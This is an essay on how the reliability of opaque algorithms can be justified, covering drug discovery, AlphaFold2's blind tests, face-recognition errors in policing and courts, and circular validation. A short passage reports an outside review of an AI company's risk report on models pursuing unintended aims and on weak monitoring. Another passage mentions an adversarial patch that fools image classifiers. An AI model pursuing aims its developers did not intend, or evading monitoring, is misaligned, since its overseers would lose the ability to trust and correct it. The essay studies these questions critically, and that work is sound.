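Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque programs, but objects that they explain only reliance, not responsibility. She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together form one "extended" agent, with the scientist answering for both. However, the scientist cannot monitor the system properly. Researchers once designed a printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looked less absurd.

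Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects the fourth step. He thinks people can take responsibility for a system they do not fully understand if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. Parents, for example, are liable for damage caused by a three-year-old whose behaviour they cannot fully explain, and scientists take responsibility for their conclusions without fully understanding how their own minds reach them. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard could excuse AI companies from responsibility for their products.

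The example of the child is weak, because paying for a broken window does not make the parent a good source on whether the child's statements are true. The comparison with scientists' minds is better. Koskinen anticipates it and replies that a scientist has to give a public justification for a claim, separate from the thoughts that led to it, whereas there may be no such justification for an AI system's output. Peters thinks programs that explain other programs can supply public reasons about as good as those scientists give. Koskinen disagrees in a further reply, and Peters (2024) defends his position again in *Living with Uncertainty*.

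A reliabilist does not need to win that argument, since a record of good test results is also a public reason to believe an output. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, makes this case using AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He argues that the important questions are whether researchers have convincingly shown by experiment that a system is reliable in a given context, and whether those researchers deserve trust. On this view, the fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because even if nobody understands the whole network, the people who tested it can understand the test and take responsibility for having done it honestly.

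This reply seems right, though it does not remove all of Koskinen's worry. She points out that instruments can have value judgements built into them. For example, a network that detects cancer may miss more tumours in order to raise fewer false alarms, without anyone having chosen that balance. Testers can reveal the balance by reporting the two kinds of error separately, but not by reporting only overall accuracy.

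Koskinen does not object to an opaque system that only suggests a hypothesis, provided that scientists then justify the hypothesis without it.

### The debate about baricitinib

BenevolentAI's search for a COVID-19 drug fits that description. In February 2020 the *Lancet* published a letter in which Peter Richardson of BenevolentAI and colleagues suggested testing baricitinib in patients. They hoped the drug would both make it harder for the virus to enter lung cells and reduce inflammation.

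Ennio Favalli and colleagues, rheumatologists in Italy, responded in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* by warning that baricitinib could weaken a patient's resistance to infection, including by other viruses such as those that cause shingles and cold sores. The drug blocks signals that cells use to respond to interferon, one of the body's defences against viruses. The danger was greatest for patients whose immune systems were already weak. According to Durán, Richardson largely agreed with these concerns, and research on the drug continued.

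Durán writes that further laboratory testing confirmed Richardson's beliefs. Laboratory tests could support the claims about how the drug acts, but only trials could show whether patients did better. The largest were ACTT-2, which the US National Institutes of Health sponsored, COV-BARRIER, which the drug's maker Eli Lilly sponsored, and the British RECOVERY trial. All three randomly assigned hospital patients to treatment with or without baricitinib:

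| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Deaths within 28 days, with and without baricitinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Baricitinib or placebo, both with the antiviral remdesivir | 5.1% and 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Baricitinib or placebo, both with usual care | 8% and 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Baricitinib with usual care, or usual care alone | 12% and 14% |

The results varied more than the table suggests. ACTT-2 mainly measured recovery time, which fell from a median of eight days to seven, and its difference in deaths could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER did not show that the drug kept patients from getting worse, which was its main goal, although fewer patients who took the drug died. RECOVERY was large enough to detect a modest effect on deaths. Its investigators combined their results with those of eight earlier trials of baricitinib or closely related drugs and found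 that the drugs reduced deaths by about a fifth.

The trials also tested Favalli's warning. In ACTT-2, 5.9% of patients on baricitinib developed new infections, compared with 11.2% of the others. In COV-BARRIER, the rates of serious infection were similar, at 9% and 10%. The feared harm did not appear for most hospital patients. But COV-BARRIER excluded people already taking strong immunosuppressants, so it provides little evidence about some of the patients who worried Favalli most.

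Favalli and Richardson were debating baricitinib, though Durán treats their debate as an indicator of BenevolentAI's reliability. Favalli's objection would have been equally good if a doctor had suggested the drug. The debate and the trials gave people reasons to believe one output, and these reasons did not depend on where the output came from.

The success of that output is weak evidence that the system is good. Suppose half of the drugs proposed by a good search system help patients, compared with one in ten from a poor one. A single success then multiplies the odds that the system is good by five. This assumes that we picked the system before knowing the result. If 50 groups had each used a poor system to propose one drug, about five would have had a success to report. To judge BenevolentAI, we would need the results of its other proposals, including the failures.

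Other facts also weaken the evidence. Tocilizumab, another arthritis drug that suppresses inflammation, also reduced deaths in RECOVERY, so a drug of this kind was more likely to work than one picked at random. The trials did not establish whether baricitinib worked by blocking the virus's entry, the reason it had stood out in BenevolentAI's search. People also did much of the selecting, so the experts and the program share the credit. Richardson's team called the process "expert-augmented" in the title of a 2021 paper.

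### Blind tests of protein prediction

Biologists' acceptance of AlphaFold2 has a much firmer basis. Every two years since 1994, they have run a competition called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers find proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet made public. They give the competing teams only each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain. The teams submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results.

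CASP addresses several problems that make other indicators hard to interpret. All teams predict the structures of the same proteins, and they cannot have trained their programs on the answers because nobody has published them. The organisers see the bad predictions as well as the good ones, so a team cannot build a reputation by announcing only its successes. In 2020 AlphaFold2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on CASP's main measure, which roughly reflects how many amino acids a prediction places close to their correct positions.

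The competition also shows the limits of this success. In CASP16, the 2024 round, the assessors considered predicting the overall fold of single protein domains (compact units within a protein) nearly solved, but results for RNA and DNA were generally poor. Sixty-five groups attempted 42 of these targets, and no prediction of a natural RNA structure unlike those already known scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best groups relied on human experts rather than on fully automatic programs. The field's acceptance of AlphaFold2 for proteins was therefore not a good reason to trust an RNA prediction.

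Even for proteins, a competition can test only a tiny share of the cases. DeepMind and its partners have released more than 200 million predicted structures. Zakharova (2024) points out in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers mostly accept these predictions without testing them and use them in further modelling, for example in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. AlphaFold2 attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, which helps researchers decide what to rely on. But Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that even some parts with very high confidence scores were wrong. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

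Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning cannot rest on the same grounds as belief in either instruments or human experts. CASP suggests that it can rest on tests of the predictions, which require neither a theory of how the network works nor trust in its reputation. Song (2026) instead argues that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable because of how they are connected to other scientific products and communities, and not merely because they correspond to external objects. This explains much of why biologists use the predictions, but it is less convincing as an account of reliability, because the CASP assessors do check whether predictions correspond to something outside them. If every laboratory built on a wrong structure, the structure would be closely connected to their work and still be wrong.

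### Certifiers and outside audits

Few algorithms have anything like CASP. A police officer who sends the KIARA robot into a suspected bomb laboratory has to trust someone else's assurance that its radiation map works. Schmidt and Blatt think that Durán and Formanek focus too much on individual experts, whom laypeople find hard to choose between. They argue that most users need certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards while other experts monitor the certifiers. They add that trust in certifiers is unlikely to be reasonable without free speech, since critics must be able to expose misconduct.

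Certifiers would also have to check the users' training. The KIARA map does not show when gamma rays overlay alpha or beta rays, so an officer who does not know this could draw a false conclusion even when the map works as designed.

To do this job, certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model". It lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about them. This is far less than a record of every step in a computation, though Schmidt and Blatt concede that it means computational reliabilism still requires some transparency. They think certifiers should sometimes also run something like a clinical trial. That would be wise, because certifiers can use a construction model to decide where to look for errors, but not to find out how often errors occur.

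Schmidt and Blatt compare the construction model with the documents the EU's AI Act requires. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, including records of how they trained and tested a model, and give it to regulators on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. These duties resemble part of what Schmidt and Blatt want, but Article 53 does not require an outsider to confirm that the documents are accurate. It also does not cover finished products such as a rescue robot, for which the Act has other rules.

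The law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own procedures learns little about the model unless those procedures are good.

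A recent voluntary review shows what an outsider can find with better access. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

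Recording this review only as a second endorsement would leave out most of its content. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for a reason that will stop applying as models improve. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have made that correction. Private access therefore made METR's opinion more valuable, but outsiders must take part of its reasoning on trust.

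### Whether acceptance is separate evidence

Acceptance by a community often only summarises other indicators. If biologists had adopted AlphaFold2 only because of its CASP results, a researcher who already knew those results would learn nothing more from its popularity. The summary would still be useful to someone who could not interpret the results.

Acceptance provides new evidence of an algorithm's reliability when its users are likely to discover and report its mistakes. Crystallographers, for example, use AlphaFold2's predictions to help work out protein structures from X-ray measurements. A badly wrong prediction will usually fail to fit the measurements, so their continued use of the program adds to the evidence from CASP. Its popularity in drug discovery is weaker evidence. If a drug based on a predicted structure fails years later, the predicted structure is only one of many possible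 causes, and the researchers may never find out which was responsible.

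## Rare but grave errors, and forensic face comparison

An algorithm can be right almost every time but occasionally make a terrible mistake. Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 video talk that one such mistake can be reason enough to stop regarding the algorithm as reliable. Durán replied in his 2025 defence of reliabilism, where one of his examples is a program that identifies suspects from photos of their faces.

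### Humphreys's challenge

Humphreys starts from a definition of when an instrument, such as an algorithm, provides a basis for knowing a fact. The instrument must contain an output that accurately represents the fact, or another fact that entails it, and a reliable process must have produced that output. A process is reliable if it produces a high proportion of accurate outputs.

Suppose that a program has identified people correctly in 999,000 of a million cases, and then identifies an innocent person as a murderer. Its success rate falls from 99.9% to 99.8999%. Humphreys calls this a statistically insignificant but serious error. Laid out in steps, his argument is:

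1. Reliabilists regard an algorithm as reliable if a high proportion of its outputs are accurate.
2. When an algorithm has produced very many outputs, one more error hardly changes that proportion, however serious the error is.
3. So reliabilists must go on regarding the algorithm as reliable after a serious error.
4. But some errors are so serious that a single one should make people stop regarding the algorithm as reliable.
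5. Therefore a high proportion of accurate outputs is not enough for reliability.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Humphreys supports it by comparing algorithms with people, noting that a serious error can make us doubt that someone knows what they are talking about. But he does not explain how to tell a serious error from an ordinary one, and Durán leaves this to the relevant community.

An error can be serious because of what it reveals. Calling a husky a wolf harms nobody, but it may show that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves. Suppose that such a classifier makes an absurd mistake in one of every 1,000 photos, and a sound classifier does so in one of every 100,000. Over 1,000 photos, the chance of exactly one absurd mistake is about 37% for the first and about 1% for the second. A single such mistake therefore favours the view that the classifier relies on snow by about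 37 to 1, even if it was right about the other 999 photos. If it does rely on snow, its high score is a poor guide to how well it would do on huskies in snow. A reliabilist who thinks of reliability as a tendency can accept this, because the mistake is evidence about that tendency.

An error can also be serious because of the harm it does. Harm alone is a poor reason to call an algorithm unreliable, since any program that police use often enough will eventually harm someone. Durán makes a similar point when he asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty.

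### Durán's reply

Durán nevertheless thinks Humphreys has found a real problem for every theory of how algorithms justify beliefs. He tries to say when, after a serious error, people should keep their judgement that an algorithm is reliable and when they should change it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that when deep learning fails, nobody can tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a changed environment. Durán derives three classes of error from this remark: miscalculations, such as the overflow that destroyed Ariane 5; flawed methods, such as the use of a badly chosen concept like "criminal" in Wu and Zhang's face classifier; and changes in the environment, such as the arrival of masks during the pandemic.

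Each class points to a type of reliability indicator. Durán links miscalculations to technical performance, flawed methods to scientific practice, and changes in the environment to either technical performance or the social construction of reliability. He then asks what was wrong with the indicators that had made the algorithm seem reliable:

| Fault | Durán's example | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
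| An indicator is inadequate because it holds only in limited conditions | Face recognition when people wear masks | Suspend the judgement until the conditions return or developers adapt the program |
| An indicator is incorrect | The high accuracy of Wu and Zhang's classifier, with no theory of crime behind it | Revise the judgement if a better indicator is available and would undermine belief in the output |
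| An indicator is missing | NarxCare's failure to separate a patient's prescriptions from those for her pets | Let the relevant community debate the output and, if necessary, override the earlier judgement |

All three faults concern systematic errors, which have a lasting cause. Durán treats random errors, such as a brief hardware failure, as "epistemic bad luck" that need not count against an algorithm. He proposes telling the two apart by running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error appears in independent runs, it is probably systematic.

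This test is useful for catching hardware faults but not for much else. Many face recognition programs always give the same answer to the same pair of photos, so a repeated error shows that the program has a problem with that pair, but not how many other pairs cause the same problem. Language models, by contrast, can vary in their answers. If a model has a 1% chance of making a certain serious error each time it runs, a second run will avoid the error 99% of the time, so a good second answer is little reason to dismiss the first as bad luck.

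Durán's treatment of incorrect indicators also achieves less than he wants. For Wu and Zhang's classifier, the better indicator would exclude facial traits and draw on social, economic and psychological theories of crime. The classifier could never satisfy this indicator because its only input is faces, so anyone who adopted the indicator would have to reject the classifier and build something else. Rejecting it is right, but that does not protect an algorithm's reliability, which is the purpose of Durán's conditions.

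The condition for missing indicators is unclear about what the community overrides. In the 2025 article, doctors and scientists who confirm that NarxCare is reliable can override a decision to stop trusting it. In *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, the slides for a talk in Spanish, Durán gives the community a veto over outputs and uses the same patient as a case where people should give up their belief. The two versions are compatible if one separates the program from the output. A doctor who learns about the pets should reject the flag on this patient, but may still have good reason to rely on NarxCare for patients without pets. Ferrario and colleagues allow for this by saying that reliability provides "defeasible" reasons to use an output, which further information can defeat.

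### Whether reliability keeps its meaning

Each fault in Durán's scheme is a way a success rate can mislead. Developers may have measured the rate before people wore masks, checked it against bad labels, or averaged it over patients with and without pets. On this reading, his conditions help people estimate success rates properly, and reliability means what it meant in Goldman's theory.

But some of Durán's remarks change what "reliable" means. He writes in a footnote that accuracy should cover the correctness, robustness and "overall reliability" of the procedures behind an output, as well as whether the output matches the facts. If a reliable algorithm is one with mostly accurate outputs, and accuracy depends partly on reliability, the definition is circular. At the end of the article he also considers making reliability depend on the quality of outputs as well as their quantity. He had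 gone further a year earlier, in a paper with three scientists at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed et al., 2024) says that computational reliabilism tolerates even low predictive accuracy, as long as the algorithm keeps producing outputs with scientific value. An algorithm whose predictions were usually false might then be reliable.

Durán could answer Humphreys without any of these changes by treating the severity of errors as separate from reliability. Two face recognition programs might each be wrong once in 10,000 times, but one program's errors lock people out of their phones, while the other's lead to the arrest of innocent people. The programs would be equally reliable, but people would have much more reason to check the second one's outputs before acting on them. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) likewise argue in *Why Reliabilism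 Is Not Enough* that in some high-stakes areas people also need a moral justification, which reliabilism does not provide.

The success rate still depends on which outputs are counted. When police search for a face, nearly all the program's comparisons involve photos of different people, and it correctly rejects nearly all of them. The police act only on the few comparisons that it reports as matches.

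### One false match in a million

Suppose that a program wrongly reports a match in one of every million comparisons between different people. Police use it to search a database for the face of a robber. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that the database contains exactly one photo of the robber and that the program always finds it. The expected number of false matches is roughly the number of photos multiplied by the error rate:

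| Photos in the database | False matches per search | Share of reported matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10 million | 10 | 9% |
| 100 million | 100 | 1% |

The shares in the last column cover all matches reported over many searches. In every row, the program is right in 99.9999% of its comparisons, yet with 100 million photos a reported match is almost certainly wrong. If the robber is not in the database, every match is wrong. This matters in practice because police agencies across the United States now routinely use face recognition in investigations, according to *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?*, an article on face recognition and the rights of defendants.

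The calculation explains part of the appeal of Humphreys's argument. Errors that are a negligible share of all comparisons can make up most of the outputs that people believe. A reliabilist can account for this by measuring the success rate among reported matches, without adding the severity of errors to the definition of reliability.

Garvie (2023) explains that in real searches the program usually returns a ranked list of candidates, from none to several hundred, and an officer decides which one, if any, is a likely match. The officer may choose the wrong person, whether or not the right person is on the list. Most agencies treat the result only as a lead, which is sensible given the figures above.

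Treating a search result as more than a lead can do great harm. After a robbery at a watch store in Detroit, the Michigan State Police searched for a face from the security footage, and the program returned an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. Williams had been nowhere near the store, but the police arrested him. The Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013* describes this as the first publicly known wrongful arrest to result from misuse of the technology, and mentions several later ones in Detroit. The error was grave for Williams, but searches of a large database are expected to return false candidates. One more false candidate is therefore little reason to change an estimate of how often the program errs, though it is a strong reason not to arrest people without independent evidence.

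### Comparing two faces in a laboratory

Forensic experts, by contrast, usually compare an image from a crime with a photo of someone who is already a suspect, and report how strongly the comparison supports the claim that both show the same person. In the procedure Durán and colleagues describe, a program first gives the two images a similarity score. The expert then collects other pairs of images with similar lighting, resolution and angle, some showing the same person and some showing different people, and works out how common that score is in each group.

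If 2% of same-person pairs get about that score but only 0.002% of different-person pairs do, the score is 1,000 times as likely if the images show the same person. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds, as the strength of a reliability indicator does. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect is the person in the image at 1 to 100, the score raises them to 10 to 1. But if police found the suspect only by searching ten million photos, the odds rise from about 1 to 10 million to about 1 to 10,000.

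Durán and colleagues point out that the belief in need of justification is then about the likelihood ratio, not about who is in the image. This affects Humphreys's challenge, because a correct ratio can still support identifying the wrong person. Even a perfectly calibrated program will sometimes give a ratio of 1,000 or more when comparing images of different people, though in at most one of every 1,000 such comparisons. Such a ratio could be disastrous for an innocent suspect even though it is correct.

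One suitable way to judge such outputs is by how close they come to the correct probabilities. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) applies a similar standard to degrees of confidence, on which a person's confidence that an AI system is trustworthy is justified if it results from a process that tends to bring confidence close to the objective probability.

Durán and colleagues apply all three types of indicator to face and voice comparison:

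- The technical indicators include tests of the program in general, of its use in forensic work, and of its performance on data like those in the case. An expert with a blurred image should use similarly blurred images, and one comparing women's voices should use recordings of women. Calibration, repeated comparisons on different samples of data, and code review also count.
- The main scientific indicator is the everyday fact that faces and voices identify people. Durán and colleagues contrast this with the discredited idea that faces reveal criminality.
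- The social indicators include peer review, published standards, certified experts and acceptance by forensic scientists.

They expect expert witnesses to rely mostly on technical indicators, and judges and juries to rely mostly on social ones, which are easier for outsiders to check. The scientific indicator is the weakest of the three in difficult cases. People recognise their friends easily but often make mistakes when matching photos of strangers, and a blurred image may not contain enough detail for any method to work.

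A laboratory can document its own tests, the images it chose and the qualifications of its staff, but it often cannot document how a commercial program was trained, because the company keeps this secret. Durán and colleagues suggest relying more on social indicators in such cases, with experts having a say in the final decision. This is a poor substitute, since those experts don't know how the program was trained either. Further tests on images like those in the case would help more, and a laboratory with a copy of the program can run them without knowing how it works.

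The paper concludes that people are justified in believing the outputs of forensic face and voice comparison, but it gives no error rate for any such system. This conclusion is too general for a trial, where the question is how well one version of one program works on one kind of image.

### What courts ask about error rates

US federal courts judge scientific evidence partly by the factors in *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. A court opinion published by FindLaw lists five: whether the method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance in the field. Durán's 2025 article attributes the demand for known error rates to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule requires reliable methods but does not mention error rates, which are one of the *Daubert* factors.

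Rare errors are hard to measure. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) recounts that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences in 2009 and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 2016 both called for studies of how often forensic methods go wrong. If a method makes no errors in a small study, that is weak evidence that its errors are rare. A method that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 independent tests. To show with similar confidence that a program makes fewer than one false match in a million comparisons, researchers would need about three million independent tests with no false matches.

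Photos of 2,500 people could make more than three million pairs. But each person would appear in 2,499 pairs, so one unusual face could affect thousands of results. *A Bayesian approach* warns that simple estimates are unsuitable when observations depend on one another, and offers a way to estimate the risk of error even for an examiner with no recorded errors.

Defendants often have trouble getting any figures. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), an appeals court heard a case about an armed robbery at a store in West New York, New Jersey. Investigators in New Jersey had searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York police, who took a different still from it and named Arteaga as a possible match. Two store employees later picked out his photo.

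Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the program's false match and false non-match rates, how they were calculated, and whether they came from tests or real use. Prosecutors supplied only two, covering the photos and the list of candidates. The trial judge refused to order the rest, partly because the prosecution planned to rely on the witnesses, not the software.

The appeals court reversed this decision. It reasoned that if police build a set of photos around a mistaken match, the witness cannot pick the real robber. The witnesses are also less independent of the software than they seem, because a man the software selects for resembling the robber may look like the robber to them too. The court found that Arteaga needed the information to test the software's reliability, though it did not exclude the witnesses' identifications.

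A proposed federal rule raises an issue close to the dispute between transparency and computational reliabilism. Draft Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI evidence offered without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a revised draft and an explanatory note. According to the note, courts should usually find that a system's reliability has not been shown if nobody can explain how it reached its result. But a party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

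The rule is not in force. In June 2026 the committee responsible for federal court rules sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Under the draft note, courts should also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. A low error rate on clear passport photos would therefore not be enough to support a match with a blurred face from a security camera.

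## Whether judging reliability leads to a regress or a circle

A court that accepts a face recognition program because of a validation study also relies on the people who did the study. Someone chose the photos, decided which pairs showed the same person and wrote the software that counted the errors, and any of these steps could have gone wrong. Under computational reliabilism, we need reasons to call a method reliable, and those reasons usually depend on other methods whose reliability must also be justified.

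Durán and Formanek recognised this problem in their example of Schelling's model of segregation. Nobody can trust the model's results if its random number generator is faulty, so somebody has to test the generator, but the tests are also programs that could be faulty.

Random number generators with a good reputation can also fail. In 1992 the physicists Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong used several of them to simulate the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets. One highly regarded generator gave the wrong energy. They could tell it was wrong because physicists can calculate the exact energy of the two-dimensional model without random numbers.

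Durán and Formanek call the series of supports behind a simulation a "retrospective reliability chain". Verification and validation depend on mathematics and the empirical sciences. The history of earlier implementations depends on theories of scientific practice that can justify the methods in it. When these sources change, researchers must approve them again. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends, and Durán's 2026 chapter does not return to the question.

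A chain of steps can also be too unreliable even when each step is reliable enough. In *Puzzles for Recursive Reliabilism*, Iizuka considers this gap between the reliability of a whole path to a belief and that of its parts an intractable problem for theories like Goldman's. Suppose justification requires a success rate of 90%, and a conclusion depends on two steps that are each right 94% of the time. If their errors are independent, both steps are right only about 88% of the time.

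### Where the chain could end

Goldman's theory allows the chain to end at methods that are reliable, even if nobody has shown that they are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a series of inferences must begin with processes that do not start from other beliefs, such as perception. In a validation study, the chain might end with a technician reading a thermometer. If the technician's eyesight and the methods in between are reliable, the belief that the simulation is reliable is justified.

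The drawback is that justification then depends partly on luck, as Beddor acknowledges. Two laboratories might test their simulations with equal care, using generators that seem equally good, although one is faulty. Only the laboratory with the sound generator would be justified in trusting its simulation. This answer would not help a regulator choose between them, and Durán and Formanek brought back the demand for reasons so that they could provide that kind of help.

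Another possibility is that the indicators support one another. Durán describes scientific theory and practice as "a web of mutually supportive claims and commitments". In 2018 he and Formanek said that researchers can use different simulations to support each other's reliability, and that scientific knowledge depends on simulations as much as simulations depend on it. If claims support one another, there is no final claim left without support. But the claims can be consistent and still all be wrong, as when several tests use the same faulty records.

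If fitting together were enough for justification, computational reliabilism would also have turned into coherentism, a rival theory on which beliefs are justified by how well they cohere. Coherentism does not remove the circle either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports James Van Cleve's objection that a coherentist can use the same circular reasoning, with the premises and the conclusion becoming justified together instead of one after the other.

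The chain could also end at whatever a scientific community does not currently doubt. Alston (1986) discusses such a view, contextualism, in *Epistemic Circularity* and traces it to the philosophers Charles Peirce and John Dewey. On this view, every justification takes some beliefs for granted, and people can question those beliefs on another occasion only by taking others for granted. This describes laboratory practice well, since a team testing a climate model does not begin by checking arithmetic. It also fits the account given by Ferrario and colleagues, who describe the social indicators as practices that keep reliability "contestable, auditable, and corrigible over time".

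But a lack of doubt is weak evidence of reliability. The engineers of Ariane 5 considered its guidance unit fully qualified, but a fault in the unit's software destroyed the rocket. If a belief were justified whenever nobody doubted it, a community could justify more of its beliefs by asking fewer questions.

Alston thinks contextualists overlook the difference between justifying a belief, which is something people do, and being justified in holding it. The beliefs a community takes for granted may be justified even though nobody has argued for them. Computational reliabilism could use this distinction to combine Goldman's answer with the contextualist one. Researchers' current doubts would explain which checks they carry out, and the actual reliability of their methods would determine whether they were justified in stopping at those checks. This is probably the best answer available to Durán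 and Formanek, though it means that researchers can never be certain they were justified in stopping.

### Roxanne's gas gauge

If a reliable method can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to trust it, learning that the method is reliable may be too easy. Jonathan Vogel raised this objection in 2000 with the case of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's gas gauge indicates. The gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so. As Titelbaum describes the case, Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and concludes that the reading is correct. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way.

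Every process she uses is reliable, including her eyesight, the gauge and her reasoning from many cases to a general rule, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping and thinks that a theory that allows it must be wrong.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises more widely, for any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. Requiring knowledge of reliability first leads to an ancient sceptical problem, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. To find out whether a source is reliable, people need to know whether some of its outputs are true, and for that they need a source they already know to be reliable.

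Computational reliabilism inherits Roxanne's problem because it does not require people to have reasons for trusting a simulation before believing its outputs. A researcher could form 1,000 justified beliefs from a reliable simulation's outputs, compare the beliefs with those outputs, and find that they all match. The researcher must then give reasons for calling the simulation reliable, and Durán and Formanek's account does not rule out citing the 1,000 matches.

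They could rule this out by adopting a restriction that several philosophers have proposed, which is to reject investigations that could never count against the claim under investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these "No Lose Investigations". Roxanne's method is an example, because it would have given her gauge the same perfect record even if the gauge had been stuck on "full".

### Labels that come from the program itself

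Developers can make Roxanne's mistake when they test a program. Suppose that a program sorts 1,000 scans into "cancer" and "no cancer", and that the developers need correct labels to compare with its answers. They could get the labels in three ways:

- They could use the program's own answers.
- They could show specialists the program's answers and ask for corrections. Suppose the specialists correct 40% of the errors, miss the rest and add none.
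- They could use biopsies, examined by pathologists who have not seen the program's answers. Suppose the biopsy results are wrong 2% of the time, whether or not the program is right.

The table shows the accuracy that the developers would measure for a good program and for a poor one:

| Source of the labels | Program that is right 90% of the time | Program that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
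| The program's own answers | 100% | 100% |
| Specialists correcting its answers | 96% | 88% |
| Independent biopsies | 88.4% | 69.2% |

Scoring each program against its own answers gives both a perfect score, so that score is no evidence of reliability. Scoring them against the specialists' labels shows which program is better, but makes the poor one look almost as good as the better one really is. The second test is only partly circular, but it could still badly mislead a hospital, because each error the specialists miss counts as a success.

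Both programs appear slightly less accurate than they are when checked against the biopsies, because a correct answer counts as an error when the biopsy is wrong. The biopsies are still by far the best of the three, even though nobody has traced their reliability back to a final foundation. The developers only need biopsies that are fairly accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the program's.

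### Which circles do harm

Alston would not reject every argument that uses a source to support its own reliability. He distinguishes logical from epistemic circularity. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, and such an argument can never justify anything new. An argument is epistemically circular if its conclusion isn't a premise but people rely on the conclusion in practice when they accept the premises.

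Alston's main example is sense perception. To check someone's report of a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another person can look for the bird or examine a photograph, but both require sight. Anyone who cites many confirmed reports as evidence that perception is reliable has therefore relied on perception to confirm them. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use the source itself, and he thinks memory and reasoning are plausibly basic too.

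He argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that it is there, the argument's premises are justified before anyone has considered whether perception is reliable. The argument can't persuade someone who distrusts perception, since that person won't accept the premises. It also does little to distinguish good sources from bad ones. Alston later pointed out that someone could also say that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its record can show that it is.

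Roxanne's argument has the same form, so calling it epistemically circular does not explain why it seems so much worse. One difference is that she could instead fill the tank and see how much gas it takes, whereas nobody can check perception as a whole without perceiving something.

Another difference is that perception can produce evidence against itself, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. In 1999 Goldman suggested that if vision made random errors, people would notice because their beliefs would keep contradicting one another. His argument doesn't cover consistent errors. Likewise, developers who run a program several times on the same scan may discover that its answers are erratic, but not that it always mistakes a certain harmless shadow for a tumour.

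A circular test is most harmful when the method would pass even if it were unreliable and people could have used an independent test instead. Such a test gives no more support to a good method than to a bad one. A reliabilist can explain the harm this way and still hold that some beliefs are justified before anyone has defended their source.

Alston also shows why the demand for reasons must stop somewhere. Suppose a belief is justified only if the believer is justified in thinking that its source is reliable. By the same reasoning, the believer would need a further justified belief that this larger condition is reliable, and so on without end. Alston asks why, if people may stop at some point, they may not stop "at the outset".

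This is a serious challenge to Durán and Formanek if their second step is a condition that every justified belief must meet, but less so if it concerns what people should do when somebody asks whether a method is reliable. In that case, researchers can answer each question as it comes up, and a belief can be justified before they have answered them all. Alston calls answering every such question full reflective justification, and argues that nobody can achieve it for any belief.

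### AI systems that grade other AI systems

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because people are slower and cost more. Someone then has to find out how reliable the grader is, which extends the regress. Kim and colleagues found that a grader can overrate a weaker model by accepting wrong answers that the grader would also have given.

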